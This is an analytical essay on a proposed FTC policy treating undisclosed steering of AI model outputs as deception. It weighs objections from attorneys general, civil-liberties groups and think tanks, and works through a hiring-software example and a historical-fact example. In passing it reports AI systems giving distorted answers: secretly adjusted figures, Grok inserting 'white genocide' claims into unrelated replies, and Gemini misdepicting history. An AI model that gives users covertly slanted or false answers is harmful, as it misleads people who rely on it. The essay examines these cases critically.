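The theory is therefore about a company's aims rather than the accuracy of its model's answers. Suppose a model understates the share of chefs who are women because its training data does. The company has deceived nobody, provided that it hasn't exaggerated the model's reliability. If the company secretly raised the figure for ideological reasons, it might be liable even if the new figure were closer to labour statistics. Someone checking the model against those statistics would count the change as a correction.

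Design decisions are also hard to separate from technical limits. In comments led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), 21 state attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, so leaving them in would then be a choice. Hallucinations are already partly the result of choices, since the usual tests reward confident guessing.

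Under the FTC's theory, a company can avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to prioritise. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, nor would a single notice that was later moved to the fine print. The further those priorities are from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. As Moriarty points out, the legal analysis applies to claims companies make about their models, not to the models' outputs. A company could give a chatbot any politics it liked if it disclosed them.

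This makes the fifth step hard to defend. If disclosure prevents deception, a company can obey Colorado's law without violating Section 5 by telling its users how it has complied with the state law. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could respond that state laws make hidden steering more likely because they push developers to make adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. The courts haven't ruled on this theory, and a policy statement can't override a state law by itself.

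### What users expect

The FTC cites a finding from the AI company Anthropic, that over 90% of users don't check the facts its model gives them, as evidence that people trust AI systems. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents people on low incomes, replies that Anthropic's study could observe only 11 of the 24 habits the company associates with careful use, so it would have missed somebody who tested a program elsewhere or showed a draft to a colleague. The centre prefers a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, in which 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% most or almost all of the time.

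The poll is a weaker reply than it looks, because people who doubt that a chatbot is usually right may still expect it to try to be, which is all the FTC's second step requires. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* reports that the FTC also relies on a rule that a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a "significant minority" of consumers, and 21% could well be one.

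Public Knowledge and its co-signers object more convincingly that the FTC cites no survey of what people think these systems are designed to do. The FTC's evidence about the companies' promises is also mixed. xAI has advertised Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic has described its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which promises accuracy among other qualities. Moriarty adds that the FTC once rejected a similar argument in a case against the manufacturer International Harvester. FTC staff had argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe, and the commissioners answered that treating a seller's silence as deception in this way would expand the concept of deception almost without limit.

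Users may also expect a product to obey the law. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites the FTC's own proposal, which concedes that reasonable consumers wouldn't expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech clearly doesn't protect. The ACLU argues that such content includes illegal discrimination in hiring or lending. If so, an employer who buys screening software has no reason to feel deceived when the developer has stopped it from discriminating illegally.

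### Whether models start out truthful

The attorneys general object to the idea that a model's outputs are neutral until somebody interferes. Developers choose the training data, fine-tune the model and decide which answers to reward, and each source of data has its own biases. They also deliberately change outputs by blocking instructions for making weapons, and few users would call that deceptive. Public Knowledge and its co-signers agree that there's no "unaltered" model. They note that, in the strictest technical sense, a language model's accuracy is how well it matches its training text, not how well it matches the world.

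This is a good answer to the phrase "truthful outputs", but some changes can still be better than others without a neutral starting point. Public Knowledge and its co-signers think the idea of accuracy is clear for a program that diagnoses disease, less clear for one that judges job applicants, and incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They still accept that individual factual claims in its answers can be right or wrong, and the FTC's example of a distorted answer to a factual question depends only on that.

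The attorneys general also claim that changes made to comply with laws against discrimination don't reduce accuracy, and the National Consumer Law Center writes that debiasing makes systems "more accurate, not less". Some debiasing does improve accuracy, as with the hospital algorithm, but prompts to avoid bias made models deny true differences in who does which job. The attorneys general have a stronger case when they complain that the FTC never explains how preventing discrimination would make a model less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on what was wrong with the data, so neither side's general claim is enough to settle the question.

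Even a comment that supports the FTC casts doubt on the idea that a model is truthful until its developer interferes. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step" but thinks it overlooks foreign propaganda. Its own research found that American language models rely too heavily on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. AI systems can easily find stories from these outlets because they are numerous, free and widely shared.

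This is selection, and the FTC's theory would not cover it, because the AI company need not have steered anything, even if the outlets intend to influence the models. FDD wants the FTC to treat undisclosed influence of this kind as a possible deception, and to have companies label answers that rely heavily on the state media of hostile governments. With a label, users would know where an answer came from, and no one would have to rule on whether it was true. If a developer instead gave those outlets less weight, the answers might well become more accurate, but this would be a deliberate change to the model's outputs.

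### Who should judge accuracy

Some critics would oppose the FTC's proposal even if it defined accuracy perfectly. Public Knowledge and its co-signers imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They argue that the First Amendment would forbid such a policy, and that choices about how a chatbot answers are editorial decisions too. A later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

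They also doubt that this administration would be a reliable judge. Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but a White House memorandum from April 2025 describes it as "rigged and stolen". A regulator that checks answers needs a reference that doesn't depend on what its own government wants to be true. They also accuse the FTC of applying its concern unevenly. Grok at one point brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the FTC took no action against xAI.

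The objection also comes from outside the administration's usual opponents. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules and counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country. But in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and wants Congress to write a national framework instead. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

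Disclosing system prompts is a remedy with support on both sides. Public Knowledge and its co-signers think that a law requiring companies to publish their prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the prompts already exist and publishing them wouldn't force a company to describe its own values. Executive Order 14319 already gives federal vendors the option of disclosing theirs. Disclosure would reveal a hidden instruction to avoid stereotypes or add diversity, but not a preference that the developer had trained into the model.

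### A hiring model and a historical fact

The ACLU regards chatbots' answers as speech, but decisions about jobs or housing as conduct that governments may regulate. "Accuracy" also means different things in the two cases.

In the first, a company trains software on managers' past decisions and sells it to screen job applicants. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 men and 100 women applied, and 50 of each were qualified. The managers accepted all 50 qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women, and nobody else. One version of the software copies the managers exactly. Another also accepts the 20 qualified women the managers turned down.

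| Version of the software | Agreement with the managers | Applicants judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 90% |
| Also accepts the 20 women | 90% | 100% |

The change finds more of the qualified people an employer wants, even though its results count as false when accuracy is measured against the records. The attorneys general are right about this case, and the FTC's own premises support them, because a customer who asks for the best candidates and gets people who resemble past managers hasn't received what they asked for. The ACLU gives a real example from LinkedIn, where an algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

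The FTC's argument would apply if the managers had been right and only 30 of the women were qualified. Accepting 50 women would then lower the share of applicants judged correctly from 100% to 90%. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs outside evidence, such as how people performed after other employers hired them. A company worried about being sued might skip that work and just equalise its results. This is the most reasonable form of the FTC's worry. American employment law reduces the pressure to do this, because it generally lets employers defend a selection method with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business.

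In the second example, a student asks a chatbot what share of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960. The answer is 94%. If the developer has secretly trained the model to give a lower number because the real one reflects injustice, the student gets a false answer to a descriptive question. The FTC's argument fits this case well. An independent figure exists and the developer moved the answer away from it, so it doesn't matter that the training data were never neutral.

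Real cases are less deliberate. Google presumably didn't set out to falsify history when Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. But the FTC's reasoning could still apply, because an undisclosed instruction that makes a system less accurate is a design decision. The ACLU and Public Knowledge could agree that the student's answer was false and still deny that a federal agency should punish the company for it.

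Colorado's law has little to do with the student's question, because it excludes systems that aren't intended for important decisions about people. The law therefore doesn't cover the example that best supports the FTC's theory, but it does cover hiring software, which may become more accurate when the developer removes a bias. The two cases can overlap if an employer asks a general chatbot to rank résumés. Even then, the chatbot's developer would be liable under the law only for uses that it had intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract.
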